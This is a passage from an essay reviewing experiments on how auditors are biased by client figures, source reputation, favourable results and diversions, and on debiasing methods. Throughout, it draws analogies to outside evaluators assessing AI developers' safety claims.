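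An estimate of $18.1 million left auditors a gap of $1.9 million to explain between it and the company's figure of $20 million, while an estimate of $19.7 million left only $0.3 million. Auditors with the larger gap took the possibility of an error about as seriously as the innocent explanations. Auditors with the smaller gap clearly preferred the innocent explanations, and 65% of them chose one. The low estimate was wrong, but its error was independent of the company's figure, so it could still reveal the company's mistake.

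Six of the auditors who had seen the client's figure ranked the test for the true cause as the most relevant, but only two of those six picked that cause. Among the auditors who hadn't seen the figure, 14 of 16 did. Six people are far too few to rely on, but the pattern suggests that an auditor can recognise an important piece of evidence and still explain it away.

The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because the manager's instruction made everyone investigate. On a real audit, an auditor who expected $19.7 million and saw $20.0 million might have accepted the figure without investigating.

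The final ratings are less impressive than the error-finding. The auditors who had estimated without the company's figure rated it 5.1 on average, close to the middle of the scale, although more than half of them had picked an error that made the figure wrong. Auditors apparently find it easier to pick the most likely explanation than to conclude that the accounts are misstated. The difference between the two groups' final ratings is also only just significant on a one-sided test, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.09.

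AI evaluators could run into the same difficulty, though nobody has tested this. Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and the evaluator's own runs give 24%. An evaluator who had read the developer's result first might be satisfied. One who had predicted 45% in writing beforehand would want to know why the model scored so low and, even if the prediction was poor, might discover that a broken tool in the test set-up had lowered both scores.

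### Why a number seen first has this effect

Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring. One is insufficient adjustment. People start from the number they are given, move away from it in steps, and stop at the first value that seems plausible. Because a range of values is plausible, they stop too close to where they started. An auditor might move down from the client's figure of $20.0 million and settle on $19.7 million because nothing seems wrong with it.

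The other explanation is selective accessibility. When people consider whether a number could be right, they think of facts that would fit it, and those facts stay in mind for later judgements. For example, the auditor thinks of a good supplier contract or a profitable new product, and still has it in mind when explaining the rise in profit. *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999) set out this account and supported it with four studies.

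Pike and colleagues designed their experiment around selective accessibility, and their results fit it. The auditors who had seen the figure early kept favouring innocent explanations after everyone had the same information. The effect of seeing the figure early on the final rating almost disappeared once Pike and colleagues controlled for how seriously each auditor took the true cause. Insufficient adjustment explains a biased estimate, but it does not so obviously explain the auditors' later choices.

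The results also have a simpler interpretation. An auditor who has just estimated $19.7 million has little reason to be suspicious of $20.0 million, so an innocent explanation seems likely to them. Anything that raised the estimate could have had the same effect, whatever facts the auditor recalled. To tell the two interpretations apart, an experimenter would have to raise auditors' estimates without showing them the company's figure.

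Studies outside auditing have not settled the matter either. Some of the best evidence for selective accessibility comes from Bahník and Strack's *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*. They had people compare New York's average annual temperature with an absurdly high 102°F. These people then gave higher estimates of the city's winter temperature than people who had made no comparison, but not of its summer temperature. Selective accessibility can explain this because the high number brings to mind hot summer days, which people estimating the summer temperature would have thought of anyway. If people were simply adjusting downwards from 102°F, both estimates should have been too high.

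Bahník later tested the idea more directly by asking people for an example after they had compared something with an anchor. The examples should have matched the anchor, but they did not (*Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*). Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) cite this and other failed tests in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* and treat selective accessibility as refuted.

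Röseler and colleagues then tried to refute insufficient adjustment as well. If people adjust in steps and stop too soon, hurrying them should leave them nearer the anchor, but it didn't in four studies with 898 participants in total. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after hints that were either twice or half the true length. Estimates averaged about 1,570 km longer after the high hints, but a time limit of about two minutes did not reliably increase the hints' effect. This was a fairly weak test, because participants with the limit answered faster but hardly felt more pressed for time. Röseler and colleagues want to discard the current version of the model, but they still think that some model of adjustment is the most promising approach.

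*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, another large experiment with 1,968 participants, also produced results that fitted adjustment better than selective accessibility. Anchors had more effect on people who had to keep something else in mind, as expected if adjusting takes effort. However, Röseler (2024) found no such difference in three replications with 657 participants. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, argue from eye movements that both mechanisms are involved.

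There is therefore some reason to doubt the theory that Pike and colleagues relied on. Their main result doesn't depend on it, because they assigned auditors at random and counted how many found the error. The mechanism matters more for choosing a remedy. Extra time should help if auditors stop adjusting too early, but may do little if they spend it thinking of more reasons why the company is right.

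### When management chooses the scenarios

A company can influence an estimate without proposing one specific figure. Some costs are so uncertain that managers present several scenarios, and under auditing standards, auditors should look at how managers considered the alternatives. Wolfe, Fitzgerald and Newton (2017), in *The effect of partition dependence on assessing accounting estimates*, tested whether the choice of scenarios affects auditors. "Partition dependence" means that how likely people judge something to be depends on how the possibilities are divided up.

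*Outside auditors should be wary of information provided by management, study shows* (Mccune, 2017), a university press release, describes two experiments. In one, practising auditors estimated what a fire at a fictional company would cost. All of them knew the full range of possible costs, but some received company scenarios that clustered around the total management preferred, while others received scenarios spread more evenly over the range. The auditors with the clustered scenarios were more than twice as likely to approve management's figure.

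For example, suppose the cost could be anything from $1 million to $9 million. Managers who want a low figure might present scenarios of $1, $2, $3 and $9 million. An auditor who gives each scenario equal weight gets an average of $3.75 million. With scenarios of $1, $4, $6 and $9 million, the same auditor gets $5 million. Both lists span the whole range, and neither contains a false statement.

In the other experiment, auditors rated the risk that a lapse in a company's internal controls would lead to a misstatement. When the choice was between "low" and "high", 37% chose "low". When "moderate" was also an option, only 13% chose "low". Newton sees this as more evidence that auditors are sensitive to the benchmarks on offer. But "low" covers a smaller part of the range on a scale with three categories, so an auditor who thinks the risk is a little below average could sensibly answer "low"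 on the first scale and "moderate" on the second. The fire experiment is better evidence because the auditors in it judged the same figure against the same range.

Safety arguments for AI models also tend to break a risk down into scenarios, which the developer usually chooses. If the fire result carries over, a report that describes five routes to minor harm and one to serious harm would seem more reassuring than a report that describes five routes to each, even if both describe the same model.

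In a follow-up, *Can Auditor-Developed Independent Estimates Reduce Management's Biasing Influence?*, Fitzgerald, Wolfe and colleagues (2020) complicate the lesson from Pike and colleagues. They found that auditors who made their own estimate after seeing management's attempt at persuasion were less susceptible to it, but their results for auditors who made the estimate beforehand went against the idea that independent estimates help. An early estimate may therefore protect auditors against a single figure but not against a slanted set of scenarios.

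### How well the effect holds up

Most of the audit experiments used American auditors. *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments* (Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker, 2021) tested 85 auditors in Switzerland and found anchoring there too. The experiment began as Himmelsbach's master's thesis. Half the participants were assistants and half were managers, and they came from more than ten firms and all the country's language regions (Hunziker and Keimer, 2017, *Anchoring and Adjustment Effects on Audit Judgements*).

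The evidence for anchoring was weakest when auditors judged whether a company could stay in business, which Hunziker and Keimer consider the judgement with the greatest effect on an auditor's report. They suggest that Swiss auditors are less prone to anchoring when an estimate is essential, but the study had 85 participants, so a weak result on one question could easily be chance. If they are right, that would be good news for AI evaluation, where the most important judgements are often about whether a model is safe enough to release.

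Henrizi and colleagues also report that auditors who knew about research on such biases were less prone to them, but only 30% of participants said they knew about it. The researchers did not randomly assign this knowledge, so those auditors may have differed in other ways, such as being better trained in general. Henrizi and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were much simpler than real audit work and that their sample may not be representative.

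Psychologists have replicated anchoring on a far larger scale than auditing researchers have. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 psychology experiments with 36 groups totalling 6,344 people. To test anchoring, they asked about the height of Mount Everest, the population of Chicago, the distance from San Francisco to New York and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Anchoring appeared in all 36 groups on all four questions. The average difference between the estimates of people given high and low anchors ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the original study.

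The replication found a larger effect than the original, which is unusual, and a change in the procedure may be part of the reason. In the original, participants said whether the true value was above or below the anchor. In the replication, as the essay *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* points out, the researchers told them which it was. Someone told that Chicago has more than a certain number of inhabitants has learned something true and should take it into account.

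Schley and Weingarten (2026), in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 results and put the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, which is large. It remained large after they allowed for journals' preference for positive results. The effect varied a great deal between studies, however, and was small or absent in some circumstances:

- People largely resist numbers that they know to be random, or that measure something else. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, too, anchors had less effect when they were less informative.
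- People who felt they knew more about a subject were less affected in the metastudy.
- Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects in studies that paid people for accuracy. The metastudy varied payment directly and found little or no difference.
- Anchors have only a moderate effect on the prices people would pay or accept. *anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found a weaker effect than early reports had suggested.

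Auditors' knowledge of their subject should weaken the anchoring effect. But a company's figure should strengthen it, because the figure is a highly informative anchor that answers the very question the auditor is asking. The same is true of a developer's test score for an outside evaluator.

Expertise doesn't seem to be enough to prevent anchoring. The chapter *Anchoring effect* describes a 2001 study by Englich and Mussweiler in which trial judges, with more than 15 years' experience on average, considered a demand for a prison sentence. Those who considered a high demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered a low one. Even demands from people with no legal expertise influenced the judges.

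### What a single faulty file leaves open

Several audit experiments and a very large body of psychology research support the basic finding that auditors' estimates lean towards a company's figure. The finding that seeing the figure early makes auditors miss errors matters more for safety evaluation, but it rests mainly on a study by Pike and colleagues, in which 59 auditors from one firm worked on one case with one planted error. The case came from a real audit, and earlier researchers had used it several times, but always with the same kind of company and the same accounts. A different error could have been easier or harder to find.

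The auditors also worked in artificial conditions, with no deadline, no colleague to review their conclusions and no history with the client. Pike and colleagues think that a reviewer might have caught some of the mistakes, and that under time pressure the auditors without the company's figures might have performed more like the others. The researchers also supplied the five explanations, whereas auditors usually have to think of their own. They think this made the experiment conservative, because it forced everyone to consider errors that an auditor who trusted the figure might never have thought of. That seems plausible, but it hasn't been tested.

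A more serious limitation is that every auditor's file contained an error, so the experiment measured hits but not false alarms. Auditors who estimated $18.1 million would have faced a gap of nearly $2 million even if the company's figure had been correct, and they might have blamed it on an error that didn't exist.

The published percentages imply that about 24 of the 28 auditors who hadn't seen the client's figure blamed an error of some kind, and 15 of them picked the right one. Of the 31 who had seen it, about 11 blamed an error and four picked the right one. If the auditors who had seen the figure had blamed errors as often as the others did, but still picked the right error only four times in 11, about 31% of them would have found the true cause. In fact 13% did, compared with 54% of those who hadn't seen the figure. So roughly half of the advantage of not seeing the figure seems to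 come from greater readiness to suspect an error, and the rest from better use of the evidence. This split is very uncertain because only about 11 of the auditors who had seen the figure blamed an error. To measure it properly, an experimenter would need to give some auditors a second file, in which gross profit really had risen by 15%, and count how many objected.

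## Experiments on how auditors judge sources and favourable results

An auditor who reads a company's figure also knows who produced it, how reliable that person's earlier work was, and whether the result is favourable. Only the first two should affect how much the auditor trusts the figure. In experiments, all three have influenced auditors, though not always in the direction the researchers predicted.

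### Does a discount reach the conclusion?

Researchers have studied how auditors respond to the reliability of a source since at least Bamber's *Expert Judgment in the Audit Team* (1983). Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, cite that work, Hirst (1994), and Caster and Pincus (1996) as showing that auditors generally consider a source's competence and objectivity when judging how reliable its evidence is. Maksymov (2015), in *Auditor evaluation of others' credibility*, reviewed 35 years of experiments from six leading journals and called the literature "fragmented and scarce".

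An auditor could judge a report to be weak and rely on it anyway, in which case noticing the weakness was no use. Something like this seems to have happened in an experiment in *Does Status Equal Substance?* (Gold, Kadous and Leiby, 2022). It gave 170 auditors in the Netherlands, with about eight years' experience on average, a client's valuation of its investment properties. The valuation depended on the discount rate, the yearly percentage that converts future income into a value today. A lower rate makes the properties look more valuable, and the client wanted 4.7%, which was lower than the industry's leaders used.

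A valuation specialist from the auditors' own firm then gave an opinion on the client's rate. One group of auditors read that the rate was reasonable and a second group read that it was too low, in both cases with a proper analysis to support the opinion. A third group read that the rate was reasonable, but the specialist had done no independent analysis. The memo to this group mentioned growing competition but didn't estimate its effect, and said that some ad hoc adjustments in the client's model might be justified but didn't explain why.

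The auditors recognised that the third memo was thin, rating its persuasiveness at 3.4 out of 10, compared with 4.7 for the well-argued memos. Yet when the specialist agreed with the client, auditors chose similar discount rates whether or not the agreement was well argued. With only about 57 auditors reading each memo, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Even when the specialist agreed with the client's 4.7% rate, 59% of auditors still put it outside their own range of reasonable rates, compared with 95% when the specialist disagreed.

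Evidence that an auditor at first discounts may also become more persuasive over time, which psychologists call a "sleeper effect". In *Re-thinking Source Credibility*, McCallen, Agoglia and Bennett (2020) found this effect among auditors who had received unconvincing evidence from a credible source. An evaluator who reads a weak argument from a respected scientist in the first week of a review and writes the conclusions in the third could be open to the same effect.

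In experiments for a doctoral dissertation, Griffith (2014) found that auditors who saw the client as more credible gave less weight to caveats from their own specialists and judged a biased estimate more reasonable.

### What a specialist's status changes

Gold and colleagues also varied how important the specialist seemed. All the auditors read that the specialist had a normal work history and about as much experience as they had. Half also read that the specialist sat on the board of a well-known charity, went to events with national politicians, was very self-confident and usually spoke first in meetings. In a separate survey, 53 auditors had rated these facts as much stronger signs of status than of competence.

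The auditors nevertheless rated the high-status specialist as more competent and more influential. Gold and colleagues expected auditors to give such a specialist the benefit of the doubt, which would help the client when the specialist agreed with the client on weak grounds. This didn't happen, and if anything, auditors relied more on the specialist of ordinary standing.

A follow-up with 41 auditors suggests a reason. The auditors first learned only that the specialist agreed with the client. After then reading the thin memo, they rated the high-status specialist's credibility at 5.1 on average and the ordinary specialist's at 5.9. The specialist's high status had apparently led them to expect a better memo.

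Status did matter when the specialist disagreed with the client, with auditors choosing a rate about 0.2 percentage points further from the client's if the specialist had high status. Almost all of this difference came from junior auditors, whose average rose from 5.65% to 6.05%, while the average for managers and partners barely changed. Gold and colleagues think junior auditors benefit more from an influential specialist's support when they have to challenge a client. The effect is modest, and on one of the two measures it was not reliably larger than the effect of status when the specialist agreed.

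In a second stage, some auditors learned that the specialist held a relevant professional certificate, and others that the specialist played tennis with the firm's senior partners. Only the certificate made them think the specialist was more competent at valuing property. But learning about the tennis made auditors more willing to depart from the client's rate than learning about the certificate did, probably because a well-connected specialist would make a dispute easier to win.

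### A weak test looks stronger when it agrees with the client

Glover and colleagues studied a bias that doesn't depend on the source, to learn why auditors rely on tests that are too weak. A panel on audit effectiveness had reported in 2000 that when auditors used an analytical procedure as their main test, it was too weak about 20% of the time.

In the first experiment, 67 senior auditors checked a bank's income from loan interest. They multiplied the average of the opening and closing loan balances by an average interest rate and compared the result with the bank's figure. The test is crude because balances can rise and fall during the year and loans carry different rates. An error of $525,000 or more counted as material, meaning large enough to matter to a reader of the accounts.

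Some of the auditors, picked at random, saw a test result that differed from the bank's figure by $146,200, which is close enough to accept, while the rest saw a difference of $792,300. Glover and colleagues produced the two results by rearranging some of the quarterly loan balances within the year, which kept the test and the year's totals the same for both groups. The auditors then rated the strength of the evidence from 1 (useless) to 7 (removes all doubt).

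Next, everyone ran a better test that used quarterly balances for each type of loan. It pointed to a material error in both versions of the file. The auditors then rated the first test again.

| | First test agreed with the bank | First test disagreed with the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the first test, rated straight away | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Strength of the first test, rated again after the better test | 2.7 | 2.8 |
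| Chance of a material error, after the first test | 11% | 41% |
| Chance of a material error, after the better test | 48% | 48% |

Auditors rated the same crude test a full point higher when its result agreed with the bank. Those who had seen a result that disagreed rated the test low from the start and didn't change their minds, so they had presumably noticed its weaknesses at once. The others noticed the weaknesses only after the better test gave them a reason to look for them.

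The auditors may have been reasonable to trust a crude test less when it disagreed with the accounts. Material errors are uncommon, so the most likely explanation may be that the test is wrong. But by the same reasoning, once the better test pointed to an error, they should have raised their rating of the crude test that had also signalled one and lowered their rating of the crude test that had missed it. Instead, they rated both about the same. By then they seem to have been judging the design of the test, which they could have done at the beginning.

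Alternatively, the first group may have lowered its rating only because the better test surprised them. Glover and colleagues checked this with more auditors, who saw both tests agree with the bank. These auditors also lowered their rating of the crude test, from 3.7 to 3.1. This drop was about half that in the main experiment, so seeing a better test probably explains part of the change and the unwelcome surprise explains the rest.

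### Asking for weaknesses first

The second experiment used only the version in which the crude test agreed with the bank. Before the participants calculated anything, Glover and colleagues asked half of them to list one or more weaknesses in the procedure that the audit team had used the year before. The participants were about to use the same crude procedure.

Among 84 senior auditors, those asked to list weaknesses rated the evidence at 3.3, compared with 4.1 for those who weren't. Among 90 graduate students of auditing, the request made almost no difference (2.8 and 2.9). Glover and colleagues conclude that the request works by bringing to mind knowledge that experienced auditors have and students lack. If participants had just been giving the answer the question seemed to invite, the students' ratings should have dropped too.

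The students' ratings started low, so perhaps they had little room to fall. Glover and colleagues addressed this by having the students run the better test as well, after which their average rating of the crude test fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The ratings evidently had room to fall, but the students saw no reason to lower them until they could compare the crude test with another.

If this carries over to AI, asking evaluators to list a test's weaknesses before they see the developer's result would help those who know how such tests fail. A reviewer who has never seen a model underperform because of a badly configured tool may have nothing to list. Because the participants judged only a weak test, the experiment also can't rule out that listing weaknesses lowers ratings of a strong test just as much. That would make auditors more suspicious but no better at telling strong tests from weak ones.

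### Wanting a clean result and expecting one

In motivated reasoning, people judge evidence partly by whether it supports the conclusion they want. Auditors seem to prefer finding no significant difference. Glover and colleagues asked 68 of them whether an auditor would rather find a significant difference or none. Fifty-six said none, nine said a difference, and three gave no usable answer. The usual reason was that finding no difference means less work.

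So a deadline is enough to make an auditor prefer a clean result, even if the auditor is honest and not fond of the client. Gold and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher for the view that auditors readily accept evidence that agrees with the conclusion they prefer and scrutinise evidence that doesn't, but can only persuade themselves of conclusions they could reasonably defend. But audit estimates often leave plenty of room for a defensible conclusion that suits the client.

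Auditors could produce the same results if they expected favourable evidence but had no preference for it. They rarely find material errors, and people tend to examine evidence critically only when it contradicts their expectations. In the bank experiment, agreement with the client was both the preferred and the expected result, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Preference and expectation would have different consequences for AI evaluation. If preference is the main cause, the bias should follow whatever the evaluator wants. An evaluator who hopes to keep working with a developer might overrate a weak test that makes the model look safe, while one who hopes to publish a striking finding might overrate a weak test that makes it look dangerous. If expectation is the main cause, evaluators should be least critical of the results they are used to seeing, so a long run of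 models that pass would make them less careful with the next one.

### How a good record colours new evidence

Auditors have to compare a company's past estimates with what happened later, to see whether its managers tend to be biased. Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright tested what other effects this comparison has in *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors' Scrutiny*. Sixty-three senior auditors reviewed a company's valuation of an investment that had no comparable market price. As in the property case, the value depended on a discount rate, and the managers wanted to use a low rate of 11%.

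The managers supported their rate by citing three companies that supposedly resembled the investment. The closest match had a rate of 14.5%, and the second closest had a rate of 10.5%. The third had a rate of 9% and was either a poor match or a very poor one, depending on the version of the file. Auditors could see how similar each company was to the investment by comparing industry, products, age and size.

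Some auditors read that the company's earlier valuations of other investments had needed no correction once market prices became available, while the rest read that they had turned out to be materially too high.

| | Good record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny the managers' inputs need (1 to 9, 5 = typical) | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| How reasonable the third company is as a comparison (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 2.3 |
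| Discount rate the auditor would use | 12.4% | 14.0% |
| Average gain on the investment at that rate | $6.7 million | $3.7 million |

Auditing standards are meant to produce the difference in scrutiny. The difference in the second row is harder to defend, because past valuations of other investments don't make this company more similar to the investment. That difference apparently affected the auditors' own valuations, which differed by $3 million. Bhattacharjee and colleagues got consistent results in a second experiment on a different kind of estimate, in which the record concerned obsolete stock.

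They also argue that a good record made the auditors less discerning, because those who read about one rated the poor match and the very poor match about equally. This argument is less convincing, because the statistical test they used would probably have given a positive result even if the good record had only made auditors more lenient in general. The valuations don't show the pattern either. Replacing the poor match with the very poor one lowered the average gain by about $2.4 million among auditors who had read about a good record, and by about $2.6 million among the others.

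The effect on what auditors would do next was also smaller than one would expect from their valuations. The two groups gave similar ratings when asked directly how appropriate the managers' 11% was. But 76% of those who had read about a bad record chose a next step that showed concern, nearly always calling their manager immediately, compared with 52% of those who had read about a good one.

Every auditor read about either a good or a bad record, so the experiment can't show whether the good record made them less sceptical or the bad one made them more sceptical. *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* (Payne and Ramsay, 2005) did include a neutral group. Auditors who began with a low rating of the client's fraud risk were less sceptical than those with no rating, and those who began with a moderate or high rating were more sceptical. Among senior auditors, however,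 those with a high rating were no more sceptical than those with no rating. Overall, junior staff were more sceptical than seniors.

Payne and Ramsay measured scepticism by how truthful the auditors thought the client was. Some of the difference is therefore expected, because people who hear that fraud is unlikely should think the client more truthful. The result for seniors is more troubling, because it suggests that a warning may have little effect on the people who supervise much of the work.

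A client's reputation may affect how large an error must be for auditors to consider it material. In *The Influence of Client Integrity and Competence and Auditor Characteristics*, Bernardi and Arnold gave 494 auditors from five large firms a case about a client described as having high integrity and competence, low integrity and competence, or with no such description. The auditors' materiality estimates depended partly on which client they had.

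### When it is rational to trust a good record

Some of this trust must be justified, because a source that has been right before is more likely to be right again. An evaluator who ignored a developer's record would be discarding evidence, but it is hard to count that record only once and use it for the right purpose.

In the earlier example of a danger test, an honest "below" from the developer cut the chance that the model was dangerous from 20% to about 5%. If the developer's good record justifies starting at 10% instead, the same result lowers the chance to 2.4%. An evaluator who also treats the test as twice as strong because the company seems so reliable gets 1.2%. If the only reason for giving the test more weight is the same general good impression that justified starting at 10%, the evaluator has counted the record twice. The auditors who found the third company more comparable may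 have double-counted in much the same way.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to establish the right answer by consulting ten audit partners. Without information about the company's record, all ten chose a discount rate of at least 14%, with an average of 14.7%. After they learned of a good or a bad record, all ten said it didn't change their view of the comparison companies, and nine kept the same discount rate. The tenth, who had read about a bad record, raised it from 15% to 16%.

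By that standard, reading about a bad record did not harm the senior auditors' judgement, since their average of 14.0% was close to the partners' figures. The seniors who read about a good record were well below those figures. But the partners had an easier task. They had already committed to an answer when they learned about the record, and then had to say whether it mattered, which most professionals would deny. The seniors read about the record first and may never have noticed its influence. Partners might have done no better if they had read about it first too.

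The partners' answers support a distinction between evidence reviewers can inspect and evidence they can't. Anyone with the file could see that the third company was a poor match, so the managers' record added nothing. A source's record is more relevant when the reviewer has to take the source's word. If an evaluator can't see how a developer ran a test, but outsiders have reproduced several of the developer's earlier results, the evaluator can reasonably give the new result more weight. AI evaluators often can't inspect what they receive, so they may have better reason than auditors to rely on a source's record, provided the record is real.

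Two or three accurate claims are only weak evidence that a developer is careful. If a careful developer's claims hold up 95% of the time and a careless one's 70%, two sound claims in a row are only about 1.8 times as likely to come from the careful developer. Claims also count towards a developer's record only once they have been independently checked. In the experiment, market prices eventually showed whether the company's earlier valuations had been right. An untested safety claim gives an evaluator no evidence of the developer's accuracy, even if no disaster followed.

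### When the client points somewhere else

Companies can influence auditors without mentioning the figure they want to protect. In *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, Luippold (2009) tested two ways of drawing auditors away from such a figure. Seventy-six auditors, with an average of four years' experience, searched a company's accounts for errors. The company had understated staff pay by about $450,000, which let it beat analysts' profit forecasts.

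The first tactic was a warning that seemed helpful. Some auditors read that the person in charge of the company's long-term assets had left six months earlier, and that the replacement came from the factory floor with very little accounting experience. The second tactic was to plant two easy-to-find errors as decoys in the accounts for those assets, where they cancelled each other out. Some auditors saw one tactic, some saw both and some saw neither.

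| What the auditors met | Found the pay error | Found it, leaving out auditors with five or more wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tactic | 6 of 19 (32%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Decoys only | 6 of 19 (32%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Warning about accounts that were in fact clean | 5 of 21 (24%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Warning about accounts that contained the decoys | 8 of 17 (47%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Decoys alone made no difference. Decoys combined with the warning seem to have backfired on the company, presumably because auditors who found errors where they had been told to expect them became suspicious of everything else. Sending auditors to accounts without errors, however, may have worked. Those auditors also took longest, about 62 minutes on average, compared with 35 for those who faced neither tactic.

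The most striking figure, 7%, needs care because Luippold left out auditors who had listed many wrong accounts, reasoning that anyone who names enough accounts will eventually hit the right one. That concern is fair, since a real audit team can't follow up every suggestion, but the exclusion removed six people from the group sent to clean accounts, four of whom had found the error. With everyone included, the gap between the two groups that received the warning could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), and the group sent to clean accounts did only slightly worse than the group that met neither tactic. On Luippold's main measure, which gave less credit for each wrong suggestion, the group sent to clean accounts also came last. The published version, *Managing audits to manage earnings* (Luippold, Kida and colleagues, 2015), reports the same order, with detection worst after a diversion to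 clean accounts and best after a diversion to accounts with errors.

When managers pick the area an auditor checks, a clean result there is weak evidence about the rest of the accounts, because they may have chosen it knowing it was clean.

AI developers often suggest where outside evaluators should look, sometimes with good reason, since they know their models best. If a developer names its biosecurity safeguards as the main concern and the evaluator finds them well built, the evaluator could have less time to examine the model's behaviour inside the company and be less suspicious of it. If Luippold's results carry over to AI evaluators, a developer that admits to a few minor faults in the area it names would prompt them to look more closely at everything else.

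## Experiments on ways to reduce the bias

Auditors in the experiments above judged differently when researchers withheld the client's figure or asked them to list a test's weaknesses. Researchers have also tried changing how auditors reason about the evidence, their attitude to it, and what they stand to gain from doubting it. Most of these remedies had some effect, but it is much less clear how many helped auditors tell sound accounts from misstated ones, because a remedy may only make auditors more sceptical of all accounts.

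### Changing the order of work, or the question

Kinney and Uecker (1982) had audit seniors estimate account balances and draw conclusions from samples, and found signs of anchoring in both tasks. For account balances, they suggested that auditors form an expectation before considering the client's figure, a remedy that later researchers tested. This doesn't work for samples, because an auditor has to look at a sample to judge it, so for that task they changed the question instead.

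Suppose an auditor checks 50 payments and finds one that nobody approved, an error rate of 2%. The company's controls are acceptable if the true rate is no more than 8%. Asked how high the true rate could plausibly be, the auditor tends to start from 2% and move up too little, perhaps to 5%, and accepts the controls. The right answer, at 95% confidence, is about 9%. Asked how likely the true rate is to exceed 8%, the auditor seems to start from even odds and move down too little, perhaps to 20%, when the right probability is about 8%. This is also anchoring, but it leads to unnecessary testing rather than to trust in controls that may not work.

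A task force of the American Institute of CPAs used the results when it wrote its standard on audit sampling. The procedure produces more false alarms but misses fewer problems. The previous year's results may have helped in a similar way in Presutti's experiment, by making auditors less confident that the sample's error rate was acceptable.

Forensic scientists face a similar problem. Crime-scene samples often contain DNA from several people, and an analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may read ambiguous traces as a match. In 2008, a group of scientists proposed "sequential unmasking", in which the analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's profile. Later versions let analysts revise their interpretation, but only if they record the change in writing.

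The evidence that analysts need such a procedure is stronger than the evidence that it works. In *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) gave a DNA mixture from a real rape case to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts, who did know about it, had concluded that they couldn't exclude a suspect. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the evidence inconclusive. Knowledge of the case may have swayed the original analysts, but the 17 also disagreed with one another, so ordinary disagreement could explain part of the difference. The study didn't test sequential unmasking itself.

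Prefilled forms can undo the benefit of doing work in a good order. In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects That Impair Auditors Risk Assessment Accuracy*, Majors cites earlier work showing that auditors are more likely to keep last year's risk rating when the form arrives with it already filled in. Auditors who keep a rating that is too low may test too little, and those who keep one that is too high waste time on tests they don't need. Firms like prefilled forms because they make audits more uniform, so Majors looked for a remedy that would let firms keep them. An AI evaluator who starts a new report by copying the last one could make the same mistakes.

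### Asking for the other side

In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies to judge, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People usually find more fault with the study they disagree with, and telling the students to be fair and objective did little to reduce this bias. It helped much more to have them ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had found the opposite. The same question would suit the auditors studied by Glover and colleagues, who had a higher opinion of a crude test when it agreed with the bank.

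Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) applied the idea to anchoring in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*. Car mechanics and dealers valued a used car after hearing someone else suggest a high or low value. Those who first listed arguments against the suggested value moved less towards it. The researchers chose this remedy because they believed the disputed theory of selective accessibility, but the result with the car experts doesn't depend on it.

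Their other study found that the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive, meaning that each moved the estimate by its own amount. If that holds generally, listing counterarguments counteracts the anchor's effect without removing it, and would also move people away from a correct figure. An evaluator who lists reasons why a developer's score might be too low will probably raise their estimate of the model's ability, whether or not the score was too low.

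In *Improving Auditors' Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management's Estimate Assumptions* (2019), Austin, Hammersley and Ricci had some auditors focus on documenting evidence for their preliminary conclusion and others on documenting evidence both for and against it. The second group was less dismissive of evidence that contradicted management and then evaluated a biased estimate better. The comparison could overstate the benefit of balanced documentation, because focusing on supporting evidence may have made the first group perform worse than usual.

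An earlier version, *Improving Auditors' Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management's Assumptions* (2016), used an ordinary control group and found similar results. The participants were 114 senior auditors with an average of four years' experience. The company's valuation of goodwill (the amount a buyer paid for a business beyond the value of its separate assets) depended on revenue forecasts, which depended on a new product. The auditors listened to interviews suggesting that the product might be late, wrote down the evidence, and judged whether the valuation was reasonable.

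The researchers told half of the auditors to document any issues inconsistent with their own conclusion. They kept a net count of the conclusions auditors drew from the interviews, in which a lower number means more conclusions against management. The average was −1.9 with the instruction and −0.4 without it, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Both groups wrote down much the same facts but interpreted them differently, and harder work alone did not explain the difference.

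The experiment also tested a reminder to reach an accurate conclusion, which made no detectable difference (p = 0.54). Auditors wanted to be accurate with or without the reminder. The students in Lord and colleagues' study had likewise gained little from being told to be fair. In both studies, people needed a specific task that made them look at the evidence from the other side.

In *Auditing Complex Estimates*, Backof, Carpenter and Thayer (2018) had some success with a different prompt, which led auditors to think about how management arrived at an assumption. For an AI evaluator, that would mean asking how the developer chose a danger threshold before asking whether the model is below it.

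### Sceptical wording

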